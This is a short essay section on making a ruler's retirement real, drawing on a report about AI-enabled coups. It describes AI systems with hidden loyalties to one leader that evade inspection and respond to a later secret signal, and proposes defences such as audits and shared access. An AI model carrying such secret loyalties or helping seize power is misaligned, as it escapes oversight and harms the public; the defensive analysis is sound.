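### Making the handover real

A ruler who signs a constitution can still be in charge if the robots obey him. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how a small group might use AI to seize a country. Past coups needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to cooperate, but AI systems loyal to one leader could replace them. Someone could also give AI systems secret loyalties that inspectors fail to find, or keep the most capable systems for himself.

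The report is about preventing coups, but a retired ruler could use the same three routes to return to power, so its remedies also suit a handover. AI systems should follow the law rather than any individual and should refuse to help anyone seize power. Independent experts should search them for hidden loyalties, and several bodies should have access to the most capable systems so that each can check for itself what they can do.

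The council could begin by ordering the machines to do something harmless that the old ruler has forbidden, such as shutting down his favourite project, and seeing whether they obey. They might obey that order but still respond to a later signal from him, so experts would also have to examine how the machines work. If only the ruler's own staff understand them well enough to do this, he should train outsiders before he announces his retirement.
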